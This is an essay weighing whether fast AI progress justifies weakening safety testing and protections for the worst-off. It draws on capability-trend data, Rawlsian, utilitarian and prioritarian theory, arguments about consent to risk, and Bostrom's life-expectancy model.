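# Whether rapid AI progress justifies weaker safety rules or weaker protections for the worst-off

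## What the argument claims and which safeguards it would weaken

As artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly during the 2020s, some governments and companies have begun to require tests before a new system goes on sale, outside audits, or reports when something goes wrong. Proposals such as taxes on AI profits, income support and public shareholdings would help the people whom AI leaves worse off. Some investors, politicians and researchers think speed should take priority over these measures, because AI's potential benefits are so large and it is advancing so fast. Critics answer that growth is valuable because of what it does for the worst-off, and that fast progress makes protection more urgent.

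In *The AI safety debate is confusing*, McQue (2026) described a range of competing voices and ideologies in the September 2026 dispute over slowing AI down, with no clear split into two sides. The sides are hard to separate partly because the dispute involves two kinds of rules, and a person can want fewer of one and more of the other.

A safety safeguard, such as outside testing, is a rule or practice that lowers the chance of serious harm from AI. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report for the AI model of that name, covers independent external testing for several dangers, including help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. If the testers find that a model gives working instructions for a pathogen, the company can add filters or hold the model back. Such safeguards take time, and sometimes they prevent anyone from using a useful system.

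A distributive safeguard is a rule or institution that protects people who would otherwise lose from AI or miss its gains. For example, a public fund could hold shares in AI companies and pay every resident an equal yearly dividend. Alaska's Permanent Fund already does something similar with oil, investing part of the state's oil revenue and paying residents a dividend. Such a fund changes who gets the money but doesn't prevent accidents. Its possible drawback is that investors who keep less of the profit may build less.

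The two kinds of safeguard have different drawbacks, so evidence against one rarely applies to the other. For example, proof that outside testing delayed a medicine by six months would be no reason to cancel the dividend.

### The argument in four steps

Few people who favour speed set out their case in full. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. AI capabilities are rising fast.
2. The gains in health, income and knowledge will be very large.
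3. Safeguards slow those gains or shrink them.
4. What people lose that way outweighs the protection the safeguards give.

So safeguards should be weaker.

Each step needs different evidence. Tests of AI systems help measure the speed of progress. Trials that compare people with and without AI, labour statistics, and economic models of who ends up with the money help estimate the size of the gains. Whether safeguards slow the gains depends on the particular rules, so the relevant evidence is what those rules have cost, along with the history of safety rules for earlier technologies. The last step is the hardest because it compares unlike things. Moral theory, models that weigh growth against catastrophe, and surveys of the trade-offs people accept are all relevant, as is what rivals would do in the meantime.

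For safety safeguards the comparison in the last step has a simple form. Suppose a rule delays benefits worth *b* a year by *d* years, and lowers the chance of a disaster of size *L* by Δ*p*. On plain expected-value accounting, the rule costs more than it gives when

*b* × *d* > Δ*p* × *L*

To use invented numbers, if AI would save 100,000 lives a year, delaying it by one month for testing would mean about 8,300 more deaths. The testing would offset those deaths, on average, if it lowered the chance of a disaster that would kill 8.3 million people by 0.1 percentage points. People who think such a disaster is likely will therefore accept a much longer delay than people who think it fanciful. They disagree about Δ*p*, the reduction in the chance of disaster, and *L*, the number of lives it would take, so agreeing about AI's benefits would not settle their dispute.

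The formula does not fit distributive safeguards such as a dividend, which do not lower the chance of a particular harm. The relevant questions are how much total income a dividend costs, who would have received that income, and how much more a gain counts when it goes to someone badly off. Weighting every dollar equally means assuming that a gain to someone badly off counts no more than a gain to anyone else, and this assumption usually goes unstated.

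### How fast capabilities are rising

The most common measure of AI progress is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. METR (2026), which revised the measure, reports that the original data from March 2025 showed the horizon of the best models doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. By November 2026 the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks with checkable answers.

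The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A bigger worry is that the tasks leave out work that is hard to check automatically. Developers train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which works best where a computer can check the answer at once. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that it may not be general. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot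 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Benchmarks can also overstate how well models do in everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Where the model had to succeed 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than those found at OpenAI and 41 times longer than those found at Google.

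Even if AI progresses quickly, large gains may not follow, because much of what people hope for from AI seems to require slow testing. A proof or a program can be checked quickly, but finding out whether a drug works takes years of trials in patients.

Whether AI is now speeding up its own development also matters, because if it is, the pace could rise further. Google DeepMind reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research in October 2026, and said that people remained involved even where AI had taken over parts of the work. Yet on November 29 its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) presents his remark alongside figures from the October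 report, which showed that AI wrote over 75% of the laboratory's production code but that around 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. Both statements can be true, because AI can do much of the work without changing the overall rate of progress if the remaining work is getting harder or people are the bottleneck.

At Anthropic, another leading developer, the signs of acceleration are stronger. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that the company's capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR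 disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Four reasons for putting speed first

People arrive at the last step, that the loss outweighs the protection, by different routes.

One claim is that delaying AI leads to deaths it could have prevented. Fortune (2023) quoted Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, as writing in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 that any deceleration of AI "will cost lives", and he called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argues for taking a slowdown seriously, but it includes an example of caution that supports Andreessen's claim. The American drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while 500,000 people a year died of it worldwide. No one knows how many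 of them a vaccine would have saved, because the ban stopped researchers from finding out.

A critic in Fortune (2023) asked Andreessen who was seriously calling for slower AI in medicine, and what about the lives that AI could end. The second question is the stronger objection. If failing to prevent a death is murder, then releasing a system that kills people is at least as bad. Andreessen's premise therefore makes it a grave mistake either to delay AI that would save lives or to release AI that kills, but it doesn't show which mistake is more likely. Still, the lives AI could save should matter to people who care most about the worst-off, because a patient who will die next year of a disease that AI might cure in three years is about as badly off as a person can be. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has used this reasoning to calculate how long people alive today should want to wait.

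Andreessen also holds that growth eventually lifts everyone. In a passage quoted by Naked Capitalism (2025), a blog hostile to him, he describes markets and innovation as a machine that "spirals continuously upward" and says that by 2019 it had produced the largest number of jobs at the highest wages in history. His manifesto, as reproduced on the website AI for Less Suffering, also cites the economist William Nordhaus as showing that creators of a technology capture only "about 2%" of the economic value it creates. Even if that figure holds for AI, it doesn't measure how the rest is divided among everyone else, a group that includes a software company's shareholders as well as the clerk whose job the software replaced. Eventual gains would also do little for the clerk if they took twenty years to arrive.

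The third reason is that rivals will not wait. *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (Nover, 2025) reports that Vance, the American vice president, told an AI summit in Paris on February 11, 2025 that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not about AI safety. He said the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building (The Washington Times, 2025), which implies that there is a competitor. In Grace's summary, the writer Scott Alexander describes how efforts to slow AI would mostly slow the United States and its more careful companies, so reckless developers would get there first. Unlike Andreessen's reason, this one is compatible with thinking that the safeguards are good and that everyone should adopt them.

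Last, some people think that progress itself produces safety. Andreessen's manifesto claims that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology caused. Grace reports more careful versions that she had heard in discussions of AI risk. Fast work now might lead to fewer sudden jumps in progress later. Advanced AI might lower other risks to human survival. Or safety research might achieve little until dangerous systems are nearly here, so the best plan is to get as close to them as possible, then stop and do the safety work. This last plan requires a very strong safeguard at the end, which companies would have to obey just when continuing would earn them the most.

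These reasons do not press equally on the two kinds of safeguard.

| Reason for speed | Force against safety safeguards | Force against distributive safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Delay costs lives | Direct: tests and pauses hold back useful systems | Slight, unless taxes cut the investment that leads to cures |
| Growth lifts everyone | Some, where safety rules lower growth | Direct: redistribution looks needless, or harmful if it slows growth |
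| Rivals will not wait | Direct: the careful developer loses ground | Some, if companies move abroad to escape taxes |
| Progress produces safety | Direct: the protection comes anyway | None: a safe system can still leave a worker without income |

Someone who wants rapid AI progress because of the race with China, or because people are dying of curable diseases, can consistently support a generous dividend. The case for cutting protections for people who lose out therefore rests mainly on the claim that growth will reach them anyway.

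### Why speed alone settles nothing

If METR's figures are right and apply to everything, then in one sense every safeguard has a greater downside than before, because any delay it causes holds back more progress. When time horizons doubled every seven months, a one-month delay held back a model whose time horizon was about 10% longer than its predecessor's. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same delay holds back an improvement of about 21%.

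But faster progress can also increase the danger. Suppose regulators take a year to write a rule. At the old pace, time horizons grew a little more than threefold in that time. At the new pace they grow tenfold, and the finished rule covers systems that nobody uses any more. Testers also have less time to learn how each model fails before the next one replaces it. A model that can often finish a job that would take a skilled person 27 hours can do more good than one that manages only one-hour jobs, but it can also do more harm if it goes wrong or somebody misuses it. In the inequality above, speed raises *b* on the left and may well raise Δ*p* and *L* on the right. If both sides double, the conclusion doesn't change. Fast progress supports weaker safeguards only if the benefits are growing faster than the dangers, and the time horizon cannot show that, because it measures ability to do tasks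 of any kind.

Anthropic profits from rapid AI progress but treats it as a warning sign. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in the company's safety policy for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic meets the threshold when capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra interprets METR's study to mean that it already has.

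Rapid progress gives more reason to keep distributive safeguards than to weaken them. If AI replaces jobs quickly, workers have less time to retrain, so they need more support. And if the gains are as large as described in the argument's second step, that support becomes easier to pay for. An income floor that costs $100 billion a year would take a tenth of a $1 trillion gain and a hundredth of a $10 trillion one. Anyone who expects gains this large has less reason to claim that society cannot afford to share them.

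Andreessen's talk of AI "prevented from existing" also suggests a choice that hardly anybody faces. A month of testing does not prevent a system from existing. Grace counts three things as slowing dangerous AI: lowering the general rate of progress, moving effort from riskier work to other work, and halting some kinds of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe. Only the last could end a line of development permanently, and then only for systems that proved inherently unsafe. Vance also left room for degrees of caution. Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, quotes his concession that a focus on opportunity does not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window". The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* nonetheless welcomed the speech as a rejection of risk-averse, precautionary regulation. Both descriptions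 fit a wide range of policies, from trimming paperwork to dropping tests.

The choice is between stronger and weaker versions of each safeguard, and two proposals to weaken the same rule can need different justifications. Someone who wants to cut a 30-day test to ten days has to show only that 20 days of earlier use are worth more than what testers would miss by hurrying, while someone who wants to abolish the test has to show that testers would find nothing worth a month's wait.

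## Moral theory: what growth owes to the worst-off

Whether 20 days of earlier use outweigh the harm from problems that hurried testers would miss depends on who benefits, who is harmed, and how much each person's gain or loss counts. Philosophers have argued mostly about this last question. Some add up everyone's gains and losses and choose the option with the best total. Others give extra weight to people who have little, or consider only how the worst-off fare. Two people who agree on every forecast about AI can therefore disagree about safeguards.

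### Rawls's two principles

John Rawls, an American philosopher, gives the most to the worst-off in his theory, which he set out in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He asked what rules people would choose for their society if they didn't know who they would be in it. He called this imaginary choice the original position, and the lack of knowledge the veil of ignorance. The people choosing don't know their class, race, talents or religion. They do know general facts about psychology, economics and other sciences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains, and that they share certain fundamental interests. They pick the theory that best serves those interests from a list of the main theories of justice. Nobody would choose rules that favour the rich if they might turn out to be poor, so Rawls regarded whatever they would choose as fair.

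He argued that they would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, such as freedom of thought, political rights and the protection of the law. The second allows social and economic inequalities on two conditions. Everyone must have a fair chance of reaching the better positions, so that people of similar ability have roughly equal prospects whatever their parents earned. The inequalities must also work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged, a condition known as the difference principle.

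Liberty takes priority over opportunity, and opportunity over the difference principle. A government could not justify jailing critics of a new data centre by showing that the data centre had made the poor richer.

The difference principle allows unequal incomes. If higher pay draws more people into surgery, and the poorest end up healthier and richer because of it, the higher pay is just. An inequality is unjust when some other workable arrangement would leave the bottom group better off. Rawls measured how well off people are by income, wealth and other all-purpose goods, including the social conditions for self-respect, rather than by happiness. He applied the principle to a society's main institutions taken together, such as its tax system and property law, and not to single transactions. A company breaks no Rawlsian rule by replacing its clerks with software. Whether the result is just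 depends on what the whole system of taxes, benefits, schools and labour law then does for the clerks.

### Three policies compared

Suppose a country has three groups of equal size and a choice of three AI policies. Slow keeps strong safety rules and strong protections for the worst-off. Fast weakens both. Shared moves nearly as quickly as Fast but taxes the winners to support everyone else. The invented numbers below measure each group's welfare, *u*.

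| Policy | Worst-off | Middle | Top | Sum of *u* | Sum of √*u* | Sum of −1/*u* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 12 | 40 | 100 | 152 | 19.8 | −0.1183 |
| Fast | 10 | 60 | 400 | 470 | 30.9 | −0.1192 |
| Shared | 16 | 55 | 250 | 321 | 27.2 | −0.0847 |

A utilitarian adds up welfare and picks Fast. Compared with Slow, the worst-off lose two units while the others gain 320, and utilitarians count each unit equally, whoever gets it. They can still favor giving money to the poor, because a hundred dollars usually adds more to a poor person's welfare than to a rich person's. But that doesn't change the result here, because the table measures welfare rather than dollars.

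Someone who follows maximin, the rule of making the lowest position as high as possible, picks Shared, which gives the worst-off 16. If Shared is unavailable, the same person picks Slow, which gives them 12 rather than 10. A follower of Rawls therefore wants fast AI progress if its gains can be shared and slower progress if they can't. A politician who promises that growth will help the poor and then votes against every means of getting it to them has ruled out Shared, which gives a Rawlsian a reason to slow down. Likewise, a campaigner who opposes fast AI on behalf of the poor has to explain why Shared won't happen.

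Maximin and plain addition are not the only choices. *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism* finds the argument for maximin less than compelling, but treats adding up welfare as just one possible function among many that morality might tell people to maximise. Prioritarians use a different one. Derek Parfit, who set out the idea in a 1991 lecture, called it the Priority View: a gain in welfare matters more the worse off the person who receives it. In symbols, a prioritarian ranks policies by

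*f*(*u*₁) + *f*(*u*₂) + *f*(*u*₃)

where *f* is concave, meaning that it always rises but rises more slowly the higher *u* gets.

The ranking depends on how slowly *f* rises, so giving priority to the worse-off can't settle AI policy until someone specifies how much priority. If *f* is the square root, Fast comes first, as it did for the utilitarian. If *f* is −1/*u*, Fast comes last, just behind Slow. Moving from Slow to Fast then loses 0.0167 at the bottom and gains 0.0083 in the middle and 0.0075 at the top, so 300 extra units for the top group count for less than half as much as a two-unit loss for the worst-off. A small gain to someone at 10 counts about six times as much as the same gain to someone at 400 with the square root, and 1,600 times as much with −1/*u*. Most people would probably want something in between, but that doesn't settle the matter either. The logarithm, which makes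 the gain at the bottom count 40 times as much, still puts Fast slightly ahead of Shared.

Sufficiency views set a threshold instead of giving people more weight the worse off they are. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1987 that what matters morally is whether everyone has enough, and that gaps between people who all have enough are no concern of justice. If enough means 15, only Shared passes. If it means 11, Slow passes too, and if it means 9, all three do. According to Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, Rawls regarded a related rule as the strongest rival to his own principle. This rule picks the option with the highest average among those that guarantee everyone a minimum. With the minimum at 11 or 15 it picks Shared, and at 9 it picks Fast. Under this rule, a dispute about distributive safeguards becomes a dispute about how high the minimum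 should be and whether it should rise as AI makes the country richer.

Applying any of these rules also requires deciding who the worst-off are. In the table, they might be clerks without work or patients without a cure. Nick Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse-off favours faster AI development.

### The quarrel over maximin

Rawls had to explain why people behind the veil would judge a society only by its lowest position. The economist John Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, argued that no rational person would. He had used a similar thought experiment in the 1950s, before Rawls did, and concluded that a person who might be anyone should give each position an equal chance and choose the society with the highest expected welfare. For a population of fixed size, that is the society with the highest total welfare, which in the table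 is Fast.

Harsanyi's best-known example concerns a New Yorker with two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago. To take the Chicago job he must fly, and the plane might crash. Dying in a crash is worse than having a dull job, so under maximin he must stay in New York, however safe the flight and however good the Chicago job. Harsanyi observed that someone who followed the rule consistently could never cross a street. The rule would also be useless for many choices about AI, because almost any policy, including doing nothing, could conceivably end in everyone's death, so the worst cases are equally bad.

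Harsanyi then turned to justice. He imagined a doctor with only enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy and would recover fully, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. The difference principle gives the drug to the patient with cancer because he is less fortunate. Harsanyi was more troubled that the principle puts the worst-off person's interest first however small the benefit to that person and however much everyone else would have to give up for it.

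An objector might imagine an AI system that would cure a common cancer and make most people much richer, but would also cost the poorest group a dollar a year. If nobody could pay them back, maximin would forbid the system, a result hardly anyone would accept.

Rawls's defenders can say that the problem is the assumption that "nobody could pay them back". A country that has just become much richer can surely give a dollar to each of its poorest residents. In the table, Fast leaves the bottom group two units short of what they would have under Slow, and a transfer could make up the difference even if the top group had to give up ten units for every one that arrived. The three groups would then have 12, 60 and 380, which is at least as good as Slow for everybody and far better for most. The difference principle would therefore allow the technology as long as the gains were shared.

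That reply answers the dollar case but doesn't fully answer Harsanyi's objection. Moving from 12, 60 and 380 to Shared would raise the bottom group by another four units and lower the other two groups' combined total by 135. Maximin requires that step too. A strong prioritarian might agree, but someone who thinks 12 is enough to live on would not.

The antibiotic example is easier for Rawls to answer, because he meant the difference principle to govern the institutions that shape people's prospects over a lifetime, not decisions in hospital wards. He also had in mind citizens able to take part in society in the normal way. This excludes the dying cancer patient, but it means that a theory about the least advantaged offers little guidance on some of the people most in need. Harsanyi thought the two theories would agree in most everyday situations, but he replied that the unusual cases are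 the ones that show which theory is right.

Rawls also tried to justify the priority with Immanuel Kant's rule that one must treat people as ends and never merely as means. Harsanyi found this forced, because denying someone a resource he never owned is not using him. And if ranking a poor man's small need below a rich man's great one treated the poor man as a mere means, the reverse ranking would treat the rich man that way even more plainly. Harsanyi allowed that "merely as means" might, with some effort, be stretched to cover using a person's property without permission. That broader meaning could apply to writers and programmers if companies used their work without permission to train the systems that replaced them.

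Rawls had not recommended maximin for everyday choices like the New Yorker's. In *A Theory of Justice* he reserved it for choices with three features: the chooser has no sound basis for estimating probabilities, he cares little for gains above the minimum he can be sure of, and the other options include outcomes he could hardly accept. Choices about catastrophic AI risk have the first and third features, since nobody has reliable odds and the bad outcome may be extinction. Whether they have the second depends on the person. Someone with a good income and decades to live may care little for what AI would add to his life, but someone with motor neurone disease may care about almost nothing else.

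Rawls later put less weight on this line of thought. In *Justice as Fairness* (2001), he conceded that readers had reasonably taken his case to rest on a strong aversion to uncertainty, and wrote that this "would be a very weak argument". He split the case into two comparisons. The first sets both of his principles against average utility, and supports equal liberties and fair opportunity. The second keeps those protections fixed and compares the difference principle with average utility plus a guaranteed minimum. For the second, he relied on publicity, meaning that citizens can know and accept the grounds of their institutions, and on reciprocity, meaning roughly that the better-off should not prosper at the expense of those with less. The plane-to-Chicago example therefore doesn't refute the difference principle, whatever it shows about gambling. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*,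 likewise traces the disagreement to different moral ideals rather than a mistake in decision theory. On this reading, experiments on what people choose behind an artificial veil cannot settle it either.

Reciprocity has its own problem, which Otsuka explains with a curve of possible tax systems. Rawls starts from an equal division and lets inequality grow as long as everybody gains. He stops where the poorest group is as well off as it can be, because beyond that point the rich gain only at the expense of the poor. Otsuka replies that nobody has to move along the curve in that order. If an equal division gave every group in the table 9, both Fast and Shared would be better for everyone. But switching from Shared to Fast would hurt the worst-off, and switching from Fast to Shared would hurt the middle and the top, so mutual advantage alone doesn't favour either policy.

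He keeps the difference principle, though, and would defend it by asking what each person could have had instead. The clerk, who has 10 under Fast, can complain that he could have had 16, and the shareholder, who has 250 under Shared, can complain that he could have had 400. The shareholder has lost more, but he would be complaining to someone with a fraction of his welfare. People who think the clerk has the stronger complaint are close to Rawls, whatever they think of maximin.

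### Growth that compounds

The reasoning so far treats the table as final, and the economist Tyler Cowen would say that this leaves out the most important factor, what happens next. In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018) he argues that societies should maximise the rate of sustainable economic growth, within limits set by nearly absolute human rights. He counts leisure, work in the home and the environment as part of wealth, and gives the welfare of people in the far future almost as much weight as that of people today.

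The case rests on compound interest. A country needs about 393 years to go from an average income of $500 to one of $25,000 at 1% growth a year, but only about 80 years at 5%. Cowen also calculates that if the American economy had grown one percentage point more slowly each year from 1870 to 1990, Americans in 1990 would have been no richer than Mexicans were. Over those 120 years, the slower growth would have divided income by about 3.3.

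The same arithmetic can also support Fast. Suppose the bottom group's 12 under Slow and 10 under Fast are incomes in thousands of dollars, growing by 2% and 3% a year respectively. The poor under Fast catch up after about 19 years, and after 50 years they earn about $43,800, compared with $32,300 under Slow. Anyone who cares as much about the worst-off of 2076 as about the worst-off of today therefore has a serious reason to choose Fast. For this reason, Cowen supports redistribution only as far as it helps growth.

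That is a strong argument, and critics of rapid AI progress often don't answer it. But it holds only if the safeguard permanently lowers the growth rate and the extra growth without it would reach the poor. Many safeguards wouldn't lower the growth rate permanently. If a test holds back every new system by six months and the economy grows at 3%, income at any later date is about 1.5% lower than it would have been. That loss doesn't compound into a threefold gap. A tax that permanently discouraged research might produce such a gap, so Cowen's argument is stronger against badly designed distributive safeguards than against testing. The second condition fails if the incomes of the poor grow at 2% under both policies because the extra growth goes to owners of capital. In that case, the group at 10 never catches up.

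Safety also matters to Cowen because he wants growth that lasts. An economy that doubles every few years and then destroys itself fails by his standard. A reader of *Stubborn Attachments* could favour strict precautions against catastrophe and oppose a generous dividend.

Rawls would object even if the forecast were right. He thought each generation owes the next enough saving to build and maintain just institutions, and that once those institutions are secure, the duty to accumulate more ends. On this view, a 60-year-old who loses his job in 2027 isn't obliged to accept poverty so that people in 2076, already richer than he ever was, can be richer still. Cowen would answer that some people in 2076 will be very poor or very sick, and that growth gave earlier generations the antibiotics in Harsanyi's example.

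### Applying justice to AI itself

Rawls mentioned technology only three times in *A Theory of Justice*. *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022) extends the theory to cover it. Gabriel is a researcher at Google DeepMind, one of the leading AI developers.

Rawls's principles apply to the basic structure, the major institutions that assign rights and divide the benefits of cooperation. Gabriel argues that these institutions now consist partly of software. Algorithms help decide who gets bail, welfare payments, public housing, loans and job interviews. He gives two reasons why principles of justice should govern such systems. First, without regulation, many small decisions can add up to inequalities so large that some people have to take whatever terms the powerful offer. Second, the systems deeply affect a person's chances in life, which is why Rawls singled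 out the basic structure.

Several duties follow, including some safety safeguards. Institutions that shape people's lives must be open to public scrutiny, so Gabriel holds that developers must test these systems before deployment and explain in plain language how they perform. A company's private goals are not enough to justify using AI in such settings. He also suggests that modern surveillance may make privacy one of the basic liberties. If it is, then under Rawls's ordering no amount of growth could justify weakening it.

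He applies the difference principle at two levels. At the minimum, a technology that leaves the most disadvantaged worse off in absolute terms fails a key requirement of justice, whatever its other benefits. The full standard requires a system to make the worst-off at least as well off as any other possible design would. If the worst-off now stand at 9, Fast passes the minimum because it lifts them to 10, but it fails the full standard because Shared would lift them to 16. Even if Andreessen is right that growth eventually lifts everyone, it follows only that growth meets the minimum.

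Gabriel also doesn't think it is enough to let companies build what they like and redistribute the money afterwards. Later payments can't undo some harms. For example, a benefits system that wrongly flags a poor family for fraud can humiliate them and leave them without food for weeks. Rawls counted the conditions for self-respect among the goods a just society distributes, so the design of the system matters as well as the tax code.

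Applying the difference principle to each AI system separately risks blocking systems that would together benefit everyone. Suppose Ann and Ben are equally well off, at 10 each. One AI system would raise Ann by five and lower Ben by one, and another would raise Ben by five and lower Ann by one. A regulator who checked each system separately would reject both, because each would leave someone below 10. Together they would put both people at 14. Rawls avoided this problem by judging institutions as a whole. Gabriel's standard for individual systems works best where one system largely determines someone's prospects or where nothing else will make up the loss.

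Catholic social teaching offers a different reason to worry about redistribution after the fact. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), a formal letter of papal teaching, is about safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. Leo XIV signed it on May 15, 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII responded to the poverty of industrial workers.

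The date places AI in a long argument about work and the poor. Leo XIII defended private property and rejected socialism, but he also taught that a wage can be unjust even when the worker has agreed to it, because hunger makes people accept bad terms. He wanted governments to take special care of the poor, since the rich can protect themselves. Later Catholic teaching defined the common good as the social conditions that allow people, as groups and as individuals, to flourish. It is therefore not a total of benefits in which shareholders' gains can cancel out the exclusion of clerks. In *Laborem Exercens* (1981), John Paul II put labour before capital and described work as a way people develop as persons.

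On that understanding, even Shared could be a bad policy. If the 16 units reached the worst-off as a dividend in a country that no longer had any use for their work, a utilitarian would see no difference between those units and 16 units from a good job, provided the measurement was right, but a Catholic in this tradition would see a large one. The tradition gives a government strong reasons to protect work and the poor, but no way to tell whether that protection is worth delaying a new drug by a month.

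### Imposing a risk on people who haven't agreed to it

The outcomes in the table are certain, but safeguards concern risks. Suppose that Fast might end in a disaster that leaves all three groups at zero, and that Slow carries no such risk. A utilitarian who counts only these three groups should prefer Fast even if the chance of disaster is two in three, because a third of 470 is more than 152. With the square root, Fast is preferable only if the chance of disaster is below about 36%. With −1/*u*, Fast is unacceptable at any chance of disaster, however small, because the function falls without limit as welfare approaches zero. The utilitarian answer looks reckless, and the −1/*u* answer would rule out nearly everything.

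The calculation may leave out whether the people at risk have agreed to the risk. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi at a canal bridge that has started to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing the passenger and the family members beside him. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, deciding whether to release a new model. In Altman's case, nobody knows the odds, eight billion lives could be lost, and the people at risk are not asked, as the taxi passenger was.

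The comparison is unfair to Altman in one respect, because the passengers stand to gain only five minutes, while AI might save lives. If a passenger were bleeding to death and the hospital lay across the canal, the jump might be worth discussing, though even that passenger would want to be asked. Häggström accepts that AI's benefits are far greater than those of a shorter taxi ride, but thinks the possible loss has grown by much more.

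A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 deaths on average, but Häggström won't rest his case on multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. He reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept a 2% chance of extinction from AI, partly because AI might protect people from other dangers. Aaronson calls such a limit a person's "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying the limit separately to each release. If every new model carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would be more likely than not to be extinct after 35 of them. He puts the current danger at double-digit percentages. Many people would dispute that estimate, and he answers that developers ought to show the risk is small before they release anything.

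A surgeon may not operate until the patient has agreed. This standard of consent is hard to apply to advanced AI, because a patient can refuse on his own behalf, but nobody can opt out of living in a world with advanced AI. If each person had a veto, one refusal would stop any large project, including power stations, vaccines and most of the technology that has made people richer. Häggström concedes this, so instead of the medical standard he asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In a later essay, *Full speed ahead!*, he repeats that requiring consent from everyone on Earth would amount to a ban, and settles for a solid majority of the world's population.

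Decker takes the objection further in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People put others at risk of death every day without asking them, by driving to work or passing on the flu. Decker concludes that risking other people's lives can't be wrong in itself, so the remaining dispute is over how large the risk is.

He is right that a flat ban on imposing risk would be absurd. But driving is a poor example of an unregulated risk, because drivers need licences, insurance and working brakes, and must keep to speed limits that elected governments set. They also expose one another to roughly similar dangers and share the use of the roads. That kind of fairness is missing when a few companies impose a risk on billions of people who will see little of the profit. The comparison with driving supports letting AI development continue under rules, as most safeguards would.

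Consent also poses a problem for people who want to slow AI development. A dying patient never agreed to wait for medicine that a pause would delay, but a majority of healthy voters could make her wait. Rawls's basic liberties exist partly to protect individuals from such majority decisions. A fair vote would have to present the public with both the risk of building AI too soon and the risk of building it too late.

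No institution can hold Häggström's worldwide vote, but smaller steps would meet part of the demand behind it. Gabriel cites the political theorist Langdon Winner, who argued that when a technology's impact is great enough, citizens have a right to be consulted and to influence the decision. A legislature can honor that right by publishing the results of developers' tests, debating how much risk is acceptable and setting that limit in law. Legislatures have done this for aircraft and medicines without seeking the consent of every passenger and patient.

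## Life-expectancy models: how long people alive today should wait

A legislature that wanted to set a legal limit on risk would need some way to compare the danger of AI with the harm of waiting. Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) drew wide attention to that danger, makes such a comparison for people alive now. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asks when they should want AI far more capable than any human, if what they care about is a long and good life.

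Bostrom starts by noting that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery rather than to Russian roulette, as some writers have, because a patient who refuses the operation still has the disease. He adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. On this view, human extinction is bad because it kills eight billion people, and the loss of later generations does not make it worse.

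### The yes-or-no choice

Suppose people have 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would bring medicine good enough to hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate the average person would live another 1,400 years. If launching the system has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

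(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. The general form is

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of life before and after. If life afterwards were twice as good, the limit would rise to 98.6%. If medicine added only 20 years, with no change in quality, it would fall to 33%.

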